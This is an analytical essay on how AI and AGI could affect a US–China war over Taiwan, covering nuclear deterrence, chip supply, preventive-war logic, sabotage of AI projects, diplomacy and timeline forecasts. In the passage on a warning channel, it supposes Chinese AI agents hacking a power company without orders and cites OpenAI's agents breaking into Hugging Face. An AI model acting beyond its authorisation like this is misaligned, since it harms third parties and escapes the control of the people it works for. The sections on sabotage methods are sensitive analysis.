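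Even an armed force that had overcome all these delays would face China's or America's nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power only if it destroyed that power's ability to retaliate. They point out that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to lose a major city to do so. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence could defeat retaliation, but don't try to show how.

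The ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack is called a second-strike capability. To remove it, an attacker would have to destroy the weapons before launch or intercept them in flight. If each of *N* warheads has a chance *d* of being destroyed and, if it survives, a chance *i* of being intercepted, and the warheads are independent of one another, then:

chance that none lands = (1 − (1 − *d*) × (1 − *i*))^*N*

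China has more than 600 warheads. Not all of them could reach the United States, but 600 makes a convenient example.

| Destroyed before launch | Intercepted in flight | Warheads that land, on average | Chance that none lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 30 | almost zero |
| 95% | 90% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 94% |

An attacker that destroyed 99% of the warheads and intercepted 90% of the rest would still have a nearly even chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion. In reality, the warheads' fates aren't independent. All the missiles on a submarine survive or are lost together, depending on whether the attacker finds it, and a single flaw in the enemy's command network might stop many launches at once. These links make complete success more likely than the table shows, but they also make a failure much worse.

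Hendrycks and colleagues list several ways AI might help an attacker. One is a "transparent ocean", in which sensors and AI reveal every submarine. The PLA's procurement requests include undersea sensor networks that would eventually track American submarines around the world. But the attacker would have to build and place the sensors, track every submarine at sea continuously, and sink them all at almost the same time. The other side could make its submarines quieter, use decoys that sound like them, keep them in waters that its ships and aircraft protect, or cut the sensor cables.

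AI might also find the trucks that carry nuclear missiles. Finding one isn't enough, because a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres during an attacking missile's half-hour flight. It could then be anywhere in a circle of more than 1,200 square kilometres, although roads would narrow the search. In the Gulf War of 1991, Aschenbrenner's favourite example of a decisive lead, the coalition flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers and couldn't confirm that it had destroyed any. Sensors are far better now, but a country can still hide its launchers in tunnels and put out inflatable decoys. China also has hundreds of missile silos, which can't move, but it could launch their missiles on warning, before the attack arrived.

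Missile defence would have to intercept whatever survived. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, which in space can be as simple as balloons. The defender would also need an enormous number of interceptors, but the United States has only 44 designed to stop intercontinental missiles, in Alaska and California. An enemy could respond by building more warheads and decoys, or missiles that manoeuvre, so the outcome would again depend on manufacturing capacity as well as software.

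Disrupting command is the only one of these routes that might need little new hardware. An attacker could break into the networks that carry launch orders, or use what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "fog of war machine" to feed the enemy false information. But governments have long prepared to lose contact with their forces. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which no cyberattack can delete, telling the captain what to do if the government has been destroyed. Orders prepared in advance add a danger, because a crew might carry them out after an ordinary communications failure. False information could also backfire by convincing the enemy that it was under nuclear attack and had to launch at once.

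Some of these defences would take years, but others could be in place within days. A worried government could send more submarines to sea, move its launchers out of their garrisons and raise its forces' readiness. It could also use its own AI to invent decoys and look for weaknesses in its networks, even if that AI was somewhat worse than the attacker's. An attacker might overcome these defences with a large enough lead and enough time to build sensors and interceptors. But since it could never rehearse the whole attack, it would have to trust its AI's prediction that no warhead would survive.

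### Nuclear weapons in a war limited to Taiwan

A country could gain a large military advantage from AI even if it couldn't stop its rivals from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would leave that balance intact but still let a state subdue its adversaries. Their examples of subnuclear dominance include advanced drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Winning a war over Taiwan would require even less than subnuclear dominance.

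Nuclear powers have fought limited wars. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them back with infantry, artillery and air strikes, and kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. Nuclear weapons probably helped keep the war small, but conventional forces decided who held the mountains.

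Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so China's arsenal would matter mostly for its effect on the United States. Russia's nuclear threats didn't win its war in Ukraine, but they helped persuade NATO countries not to send troops. If Chinese threats kept American forces out of the Taiwan Strait, Taiwan would have to fight alone, which could greatly affect who held the island. But the United States could make threats too, and China's leaders couldn't be sure how an American president would respond if they sank an aircraft carrier.

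Fear of nuclear war could also keep the country that leads in AI from using its full advantage. Some Chinese missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and China may control its conventional and nuclear missiles through some of the same networks. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this problem entanglement. An American cyberattack that blinded the missile units firing at Taiwan could look to Beijing like the start of an attempt to disable its nuclear forces. Better American AI would make such an attempt more plausible, so an American president might decide not to use the attack most likely to win the battle.

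## How chips and fear of a rival's AGI could bring on or prevent a war

An American president might hold back a cyberattack for fear that Beijing would misread it. Fear could also start a war over Taiwan, years before AI was good enough to decide one. A government might attack if it believed that its rival would soon have AGI and that attacking now would help. Taiwan would be an obvious target, because most of the chips that American AI runs on come from there.

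### Taiwan's place in chip supply

American companies such as Nvidia design nearly all of the most powerful AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) write that Taiwan produces virtually all the chips that train and run the world's leading models. A few other companies can make advanced chips, but in 2025 only TSMC made them at the scale and precision those models need.

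Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking depend on the year and on which chips people count. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, and the consultancy BCG put Taiwan's share of world capacity for the most advanced processors at 92% in 2019 and 69% in 2022. South Korea had the rest. These figures include processors for phones and other devices, but Taiwan's share of AI chips alone is higher.

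An AI chip also needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. In 2025 even chips from TSMC's new factory in Arizona had to go to Taiwan for this step. In September 2026 Sherry Hsiao reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan. OpenAI also turned to TSMC to make its first AI chip.

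The Arizona factory began making chips for Nvidia's processors in early 2025, and TSMC has committed more than $100 billion to further factories, packaging and research there. Donald Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. The trade group and BCG were less optimistic in 2024, forecasting that the country would have 28% of the most advanced capacity by 2032. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the country was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. Hsiao points to shortages of workers and water, and doubts that the new factories will make much difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage.

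### Who would lose more computing power

If Taiwan's chip factories stopped, the United States would lose far more new chips than China would, but the chips already in American data centres would keep working. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it knew of, and China about 15%. Its data covered only a small part of the world's AI chips, so the true shares could be quite different.

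Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 20 when production in Taiwan stops. Each country then adds only what it can get from factories elsewhere. China draws level after:

years = 80 / (China's new compute per year − America's new compute per year)

| China adds per year | United States adds per year | Years until China draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 20 | 0 | 4 |
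| 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 40 | 0 | 2 |

If American compute would otherwise have doubled every year, it would have reached 800 units after three years. With no new chips it would still be 100, so the United States would have lost seven-eighths of what it expected to have. It would nonetheless remain ahead of China unless China had added about 27 units a year. (The example ignores chips that break, which the United States would have trouble replacing.)

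Nobody outside China knows how many AI chips the country can make. In June 2025 a senior official at the US Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make no more than 200,000 that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000, partly because Huawei had stockpiled components made by TSMC. Such a stockpile would run out during a long war.

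China would also lose some compute. It can buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, but TSMC makes that chip too. Chinese companies rent computing power in foreign data centres, and the United States could press the owners to cut them off. China's own chip factories use foreign machines that need spare parts and maintenance, and a war would probably bring much tighter sanctions. Both countries would compete for memory chips from South Korea, whose shipping routes would run close to the fighting.

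Replacing Taiwan's factories would take years. TSMC started building in Arizona in 2021 and took about four years to reach volume production, even with help from experienced engineers from Taiwan. American companies switching to Samsung or Intel would have to adapt their chip designs to the new manufacturer's methods, and the two manufacturers would not have enough spare capacity for everyone.

Cutting off Taiwan's chips would therefore be a poor way to stop an AGI that was a year away, because the United States could finish the work with the chips it had. It would be more effective against a project that needed several more years of growth in compute. An attack on the chip supply could delay AGI by years if progress kept requiring more chips, but it might come too late to matter if AI could drive a takeoff mainly by improving software.

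### Whether chips protect Taiwan or endanger it

People often call the chip industry Taiwan's "silicon shield". Some argue that China won't attack because its own economy depends on Taiwan's chips, and others that the United States will defend the island because the American economy depends on them.

Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about 10% of its output in the first year. Taiwan would lose 40%, China about 17% and the United States about 7%. Losses that large ought to make any government hesitate. But American export controls have weakened this deterrent by denying China the best chips from Taiwan, so China would lose less if the factories closed.

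Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the controls could turn Taiwan's chip industry from a deterrent into a target. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, taking Taiwan would let them achieve unification and cut off the chips behind that lead. They would also have a reason to hurry, because an attack would do less damage to American AI once factories elsewhere could meet more of the demand. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress, however, that politics will remain the main factor in China's decision.

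Hsiao also thinks China's desire for unification has little to do with chips, since it is much older than the AI boom. As evidence, she reports that Chinese regulators are considering barring companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made in foreign factories, including TSMC's. If Xi wanted Taiwan for its factories, he would be unlikely to cut Chinese companies off from them.

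That is good evidence against a plan to seize the factories, which China would have trouble running anyway without foreign machines, software and chemicals. But it doesn't count against a plan to deny the factories to the United States, because China would lose less by destroying them if it no longer used TSMC.

In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan and the United States could deter an invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's factories if China attacked. The threat might discourage a Chinese government that wanted to seize the factories and use them, but one that mainly wanted to stop American AI by denying it chips would welcome their destruction.

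New factories in Arizona would reduce what China could gain by cutting off Taiwan's chips, but they would also give the United States less reason to defend the island. If China's motives are mostly political, as both analyses hold, the second effect is probably larger. Hsiao wants Washington to use its dependence on Taiwan to make a business case to Americans and Beijing for the island's stability.

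### Why a power might attack before it falls behind

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) identifies the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail. A country that is about to become much stronger can promise to respect its rival's interests, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is stronger. The rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

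Suppose China and the United States divide something worth 100 to each of them, and China gets 50 in peacetime. If China fights now, it has a 40% chance of winning everything, and the war costs it 15. Fighting is therefore worth 25 on average (40 − 15). If China waits, it keeps its 50 unless the United States gains a permanent lead and breaks its promises, in which case China gets nothing. With a probability *r* of such a lead, and a probability *b* that a permanently stronger United States would break its promises:

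value of waiting = 50 × (1 − *r* × *b*)

Fighting is better than waiting only if *r* × *b* is more than 50%. If China's leaders saw an 80% chance of a permanent American lead and a 50% chance that the United States would break its promises, the product would be 40% and they would wait. If they put both chances at 80%, it would be 64% and they would attack. Their expected losses from war matter at least as much. If the danger of nuclear war raised those losses from 15 to 40, fighting would be worth nothing, and waiting would be better unless they were certain of both a permanent American lead and broken promises.

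The example also assumes that a victory now would remove the danger. But China could take Taiwan and still face AGI a year later, from an American government that was now openly hostile. The argument for attacking Taiwan to prevent AGI works only if losing Taiwan's chips would delay the United States long enough.

A fast takeoff makes promises harder to trust. Governments keep many agreements because the other side can retaliate if they don't, and a decisive strategic advantage would remove that threat. Rapid progress also gives each side more secrets. A follower might believe the leader was months from AGI when it wasn't, and the leader couldn't easily prove otherwise without revealing its work.

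In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) suggests that the United States could make a binding promise by building a rule into its AI models. The rule would forbid the models from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any attempt to build a model without it. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. China would also have to inspect the models closely enough to trust the rule.

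States have sometimes attacked a rival before it grew stronger and sometimes held back. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets, which cut off most of its oil. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years, and its leaders knew that new American warships would soon put it hopelessly behind, so they attacked in December. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Japan's navy could not operate without oil, whereas the United States still had a far larger nuclear arsenal than China after the test. China's army and economy can run without the best AI chips, so its position today is less desperate than Japan's was.

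### Deterrence by threatening sabotage

A government that feared American AGI could attack the AI project instead of Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat could keep the peace, because a state would not try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence if it expected its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

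Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating actions. A state would start with espionage. It could then sabotage a rival's project secretly, for example by using insiders to corrupt training data or tamper with a chip factory. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, and then with missiles. As a last step, it would threaten things unrelated to AI. A blockade of Taiwan would fit this last step, though Hendrycks and colleagues don't propose it.

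*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states already deter one another from seeking AI dominance because each can sabotage the others' projects, a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Data centres are easy to hit and hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary one, and spies or hackers could still reach it. To make the arrangement more stable, the paper recommends that states explain to one another how they would escalate from spying to physical attacks, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

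Sabotage has clear advantages over invading Taiwan for a country that wants to slow American AI. It can disable chips the United States already owns, it doesn't require sending an army across the strait, and it allows the attacker to stop after a small attack and negotiate. If China only wanted to delay AGI, it would probably try sabotage first.

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and gives a probability for each, assuming that the ones before it are true:

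- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- China will then attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States will back down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). That outcome, which Delaney doesn't highlight, is the one most likely to end in a major war. All the figures are his personal judgements.

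He also says that if takeoff is too fast, it may be over before China notices. If it is too slow, China can keep up and the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. A takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. Delaney doesn't say that an attack is most likely in this range, but his argument suggests it is, because only there would China have both a strong reason to attack and time to do it.

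Detection is a weak point in the scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues say someone would need only an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone to spy on most AI companies, and Delaney agrees that China would watch American projects closely. But he says predicting what a new technology will do is much harder than finding out that it exists. Training results also vary so much that secret sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage. But a company that never learns of an attack has no reason to be deterred by it, and one that suffers an ordinary failure may blame China.

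Red lines are also hard to draw. The United States could add chips and automate research a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that ambiguity can deter too, since Russia can't be sure which of its flights into NATO airspace would be shot down. But both sides know where that airspace begins. Claude's share of Anthropic's research can grow without crossing any such clear boundary, so it is hard to say when a rival should act.

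Escalation is the most serious difficulty. China has good reason to expect fierce retaliation for a missile strike on American soil, so it might never launch one, and the United States might not believe a threat to do so. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, but he thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. A war that began for other reasons could then spread to the AI projects, especially if one side thought the other was close to a breakthrough.

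### Whether leaders think this way

Leaders would start a preventive war over AGI only if they believed that it was coming soon and that the first country to have it would dominate the others. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think it is debatable whether Xi believes AGI is imminent. China seems more interested in putting AI into robots and other applications, and its researchers are also trying approaches other than large language models. Delaney says influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that these models will ever lead to superintelligence.

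China's purchases support this view. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best chip it could buy under licence in November 2026. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought it would settle everything, would probably buy every H200 it could get. But China may not want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off, and Bessent had reason to present American policy as a success.

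Military planners can value AI without expecting AGI. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the PLA wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. That aim doesn't require China to stop American research.

American officials have talked more openly about the danger of coming second. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that neither country could risk the other gaining a decisive advantage. In November 2026 Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Such statements could persuade Beijing that Washington wants permanent superiority, even if Chinese leaders don't think AGI is close. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that rapid progress in American laboratories, more export controls and harsher language could force Beijing to reconsider.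 Beijing's doubts that AGI is close make a preventive attack less likely now, but a striking enough breakthrough could end those doubts within months.

### What the US–China talks have produced

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in New York. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Days later, when Xi visited Washington, the two countries announced plans for a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents and for regular talks, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

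In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

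A working channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent some dangerous mistakes. If Chinese AI agents broke into an American power company without orders during a crisis over Taiwan, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington might think a war was starting. A quick message from Beijing saying it had not ordered the attack could help if Washington believed it, but Washington might doubt it because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message.

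Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua, China's official news agency, said only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would go further if both sides accept Bessent's account.

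Neither government has explained what counts as enough human involvement. Volný asks in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Under the looser reading, a Chinese general could order an invasion and let software choose every target. Neither reading would limit how far ahead one country's AI could get, so the agreement does nothing about the commitment problem.

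Competition over chips has continued during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The restrictions may help preserve the American lead, but they also give China more reason to fear it.

The governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Common rules on testing could give each government a better idea of what the other country's released models can do, but a government that fears a sudden breakthrough will worry more about the models its rival hasn't released.

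## Whether a conflict or AGI comes first

China's claim to Taiwan is much older than its interest in AI, and a war could start for reasons that have nothing to do with AGI. If the war started before AGI existed, AGI could decide it only if it arrived before the fighting ended.

### A war that isn't about AI

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives examples of AI forecasts that tie a war over Taiwan to AI. In the original *AI 2027* scenario, China's leaders consider an invasion or a blockade only because the United States has more compute. In another scenario, China blockades Taiwan as late as 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, doesn't mention a possible war in its overall forecasts.

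The post gives several reasons why China might attack anyway. Xi Jinping, who was 72 when it appeared, would probably like to take Taiwan in his lifetime. China's growth is slowing and its population is ageing, so the next few years may look like its best chance. Chinese propaganda also suggests that Taiwanese "provocations" could justify force. The longer AGI takes, the more time there is for one of these reasons to lead to war before either government has thought much about AGI.

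The author doesn't argue that war is likely, claims no expertise on China, and describes the discussion of how a war would affect AI as mostly speculation.

Daniel Kokotajlo objected to a different part of the post, which had said that he and the other forecasters behind *AI 2027* now expected takeoff in the 2030s. That claim relied on the group's new model, which gave 2031 for an AI that could take over a company's programming and 2034 for superintelligence. But those dates were medians, and they used his colleague Eli Lifland's settings. The author corrected the sentence and accepted that a median in the early 2030s could leave about half the probability before then. The post now says that anyone confident that superintelligence will be well on its way before 2030 should give its argument less weight.

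Another commenter thought the correction mattered little for a war in 2027 because, as they read the forecasts, neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland gave more than a 27% chance that programming would be fully automated by January 2028. The commenter seems right about a war in the next year or so, but the correction matters a great deal for a war in 2029.

### What the 2027 date means

The common claim that China plans to invade Taiwan in 2027 comes from two American assessments, neither of which reports a decision to invade. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who then commanded American forces in the Pacific, said the threat of an invasion could become real within six years. American intelligence also concluded that Xi had ordered the armed forces to be able to take Taiwan by 2027, the centenary of their founding. China has never publicly confirmed that order.

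US officials now think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say*, a Reuters report from 1 October 2026. Its four anonymous sources gave two main reasons. Xi's anti-corruption campaign has removed senior officers and delayed the military's preparations. Beijing also wants to see the result of Taiwan's presidential election in 2028, which could bring in a friendlier government. In March, American intelligence agencies said that China did not then plan to invade in 2027.

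ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, argues that the purges make an attack unlikely because they left Xi and one general to run the commission in charge of the armed forces. But it also reports that Zhang Youxia, the top general Xi removed, preferred a deadline of 2035 to 2027. If Xi dismissed him for saying an early attack wasn't feasible, the purge would be a sign of impatience.

Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, also named 2028 at a security conference in Canada in late November. According to the Italian newspaper Il Giornale, he said China might take large-scale action if it disliked the election result. Unlike the American officials, he considered China "very prepared" despite the purges. Il Giornale suggests he may have been trying to pressure Washington, which was still holding up the $14 billion arms package.

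These officials worry about a fourth consecutive presidential win for the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which champions Taiwan's separate identity. On 28 November the party won ten of Taiwan's 22 main local governments, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks this makes a DPP victory in 2028 more likely. However, local results don't reliably predict presidential ones, since the DPP did badly in 2022 and then won the presidency in 2024.

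Earlier predictions are a reason not to trust 2028 too much either. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, a review from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, lists several. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, warned in 2021 of an invasion within two years, and did so again in 2023. Admiral Mike Gilday said in 2022 that the danger could begin that year or the next. Officials lose less by warning too early than too late, so their dates probably tend to be early.

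### What forecasters expect

Forecasting sites give probabilities instead of a single year. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) covers several deadlines on Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts. The figures below include some from a later copy of that question and from two prediction markets, where people bet on the answer. Polymarket uses real money, and TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026) reported its odds. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* uses play money.

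| Event | Deadline | Chance | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Before 2028 | 15% | Metaculus, October 2025 |
| Invasion | Before 2028 | 15.5% | Polymarket, June 2026 |
| Invasion | Before 2030 | 25% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Invasion | Before 2030 | 35% | Manifold, April 2026 |
| Invasion | Before 2035 | 34% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Full-scale blockade | Before 2030 | 40% | Metaculus, October 2025 |
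| Full-scale blockade | Before 2035 | 70% | Metaculus, October 2025 |

These forecasters consider a blockade much more likely than an invasion, as did the earlier forecasters in the Swedish review. But only 86 people had forecast the blockade, compared with 858 for the invasion. A milder action, such as a maritime quarantine, might not count as either. In a quarantine, China would control which ships reached Taiwan while presenting this as law enforcement. Chen told the Associated Press that Chinese ships could be rehearsing one (The New Indian Express, *Taiwan warns Canada’s Carney that deeper ties with China come with risks*).

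These figures are rough. Manifold resolves its question according to Metaculus's resolution, yet its users' estimate for 2030 was ten points higher, though it was made five months later. Another Metaculus forecast, *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?*, had only 19 participants. In June 2026 it put the chance of an invasion by 2035 at 41% if Beijing does not renounce force, and hardly anyone expects Beijing to do so.

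Shorter-term forecasts were much lower. In November 2025, users of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 1% chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months. China did none of these. All the market figures in the table predate the American officials' reassessment, which might have lowered the odds for 2027 and raised them for 2028.

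### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts for AGI differ by more than 20 years, partly because they are about different things.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes four tests | August 2028 |
| AI Futures model, Lifland's settings | AI that can do all of an AI company's programming | 2031 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI: one system that passes harder tests, including one in robotics | October 2032 |
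| AI Futures model, Lifland's settings | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

The easier Metaculus question requires a single system to hold a convincing conversation, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. This is well short of AGI as defined here, and the resolution date partly depends on when someone runs all four tests on one system. The harder question also requires assembling a model car, which an AI might be unable to do even if it could plan a war.

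*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a much stricter definition of AGI. AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the institute's panel has to agree that it does. By this definition, a single profession in which AI fell short could delay AGI for years. An AI that had mastered hacking and military planning but was still a mediocre lawyer wouldn't count, although it could matter a great deal in a war.

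The institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its experts gave an 80% chance. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. Without that assumption, the median would therefore be even later.

Definitions explain only part of the difference. Forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development, such as *AI 2027*, give much earlier dates than those in which bottlenecks slow progress. Another difference is that the institute recruits its panel, whereas Metaculus users choose whether to answer questions about AI, and those who expect rapid progress may be more likely to do so.

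Recent evidence favours the earlier dates, at least for software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to four and a half months, faster than the 2019 to 2025 average of about seven months. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But AI could keep doing well on tests for years before it could do every job on the institute's list.

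### Combining the two

The example that follows is only an illustration. Suppose that the chance of a conflict is the same every year, *p*, and that AGI will arrive in exactly *n* years. If neither affects the other:

chance that a conflict comes first = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Metaculus gives a 34% chance of an invasion before 2035, or about 4.5% a year, and a 70% chance of a blockade, or about 12% a year. The table uses annual chances of 4% and 12%, with AGI arriving in 2028, 2032 or 2050.

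| Yearly chance of a conflict | AGI in 2 years | AGI in 6 years | AGI in 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | 22% | 62% |
| 12% | 23% | 54% | 95% |

Two people can therefore disagree about which event comes first just because they mean different things by AGI, or because one is thinking of an invasion and the other of a blockade.

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and a median date leaves out some of that uncertainty. If the three dates in the table are equally likely, the chance that a 4%-a-year conflict comes first is about 31%, the average of the three results. Using only the middle date gives 22%. The average is higher because the possibility that AGI takes decades raises it more than the possibility that AGI comes soon lowers it.

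Armed forces also need time to adopt AGI. If AGI arrived in six years and took another two to become useful in a war, the chance of a conflict would be 22% before it arrived and 28% before it became useful.

If the chance of a conflict is 4% a year and AGI arrives in six years, there is a 22% chance of a conflict before AGI, a 26% chance that the first conflict comes in the ten years after it, and a 52% chance of no conflict in all 16 years. The 78% chance that AGI comes before a conflict therefore includes a 52% chance that there is no war in that period. If a war did come after AGI, AGI would decide it only if one side had a large enough advantage and could use it.

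### Why the dates aren't independent

The formula assumes that progress in AI doesn't affect the chance of war. But China might attack early if it feared that the United States was about to gain a permanent lead. If AGI is six years away and the yearly chance of conflict rises from 4% to 12% in the last two years, the chance that a conflict comes first is 34% instead of 22%. If the yearly chance instead fell to 1% in those two years, because Beijing concluded that better American AI would make an invasion fail, the chance that a conflict comes first would be 17%.

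A conflict would also change when AGI arrived. The loss of Taiwan's chips would probably delay AGI, although a frightened government might spend far more on AI than companies do now. The conflict would still have come first, but a delay would make the war more likely to end before AGI arrived.

The chance of conflict isn't constant either. If the officials are right about the election, 2027 is safer than average and 2028 more dangerous. Metaculus forecasters also expect "weakly general" AI in 2028, so it could arrive within months of a conflict. Which comes first could depend on the election and on how the test for "weakly general" AI is worded.

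Some events would affect the timing of both a war and AGI. A collapse in relations between Washington and Beijing could make war more likely and lead both governments to invest heavily in AI. A severe recession could slow AI investment and either discourage China from fighting or give its leaders a reason to use a war as a distraction.

### A war during which AI advances

AGI could also arrive during the fighting, as the atomic bomb did in the Second World War. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, but Japan was still fighting, and the United States used two bombs against it in August.

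AI would have more time to improve in a longer war. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by only about 15% during a four-week invasion, but it would roughly double during a 20-week blockade and grow about 34-fold in a two-year war. A long war could slow this growth by cutting off the supply of new chips. China's AI would be improving too, and after about seven months it might match the AI the United States had at the start of the war.

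The expectation of better AI could change how each side fought. If American models were improving quickly during a blockade, Washington and Taipei would have a reason to hold out, while Beijing would have a reason to hurry, perhaps by invading before a new model made an invasion harder. If China's AI were catching up, these incentives would reverse.

If AGI arrived in the middle of a war, armed forces would still need time to adopt it, but they might accept risks they would refuse in peacetime, such as putting a model into service after a week of testing. That would speed up adoption but make a disastrous mistake more likely.

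A government could begin a war with little interest in AGI and later come to see it as the way to win. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, this could lead to attacks on chip factories and data centres, secret government projects and even assassinations, with little room for safety research. But if both sides sabotaged each other successfully, AGI might come much later. A commenter on the post worried that the war could instead leave the two countries with about equal compute, and that neither would feel able to slow down to make its AI safe.

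A war that ended before AGI was developed could also affect who got it first. Taiwan's factories might survive a blockade and become part of a settlement. Washington might agree to loosen its export controls or give China access to TSMC's technology in return for peace. A president who didn't take AGI seriously might see this as a minor concession, or even as a new market for American companies.
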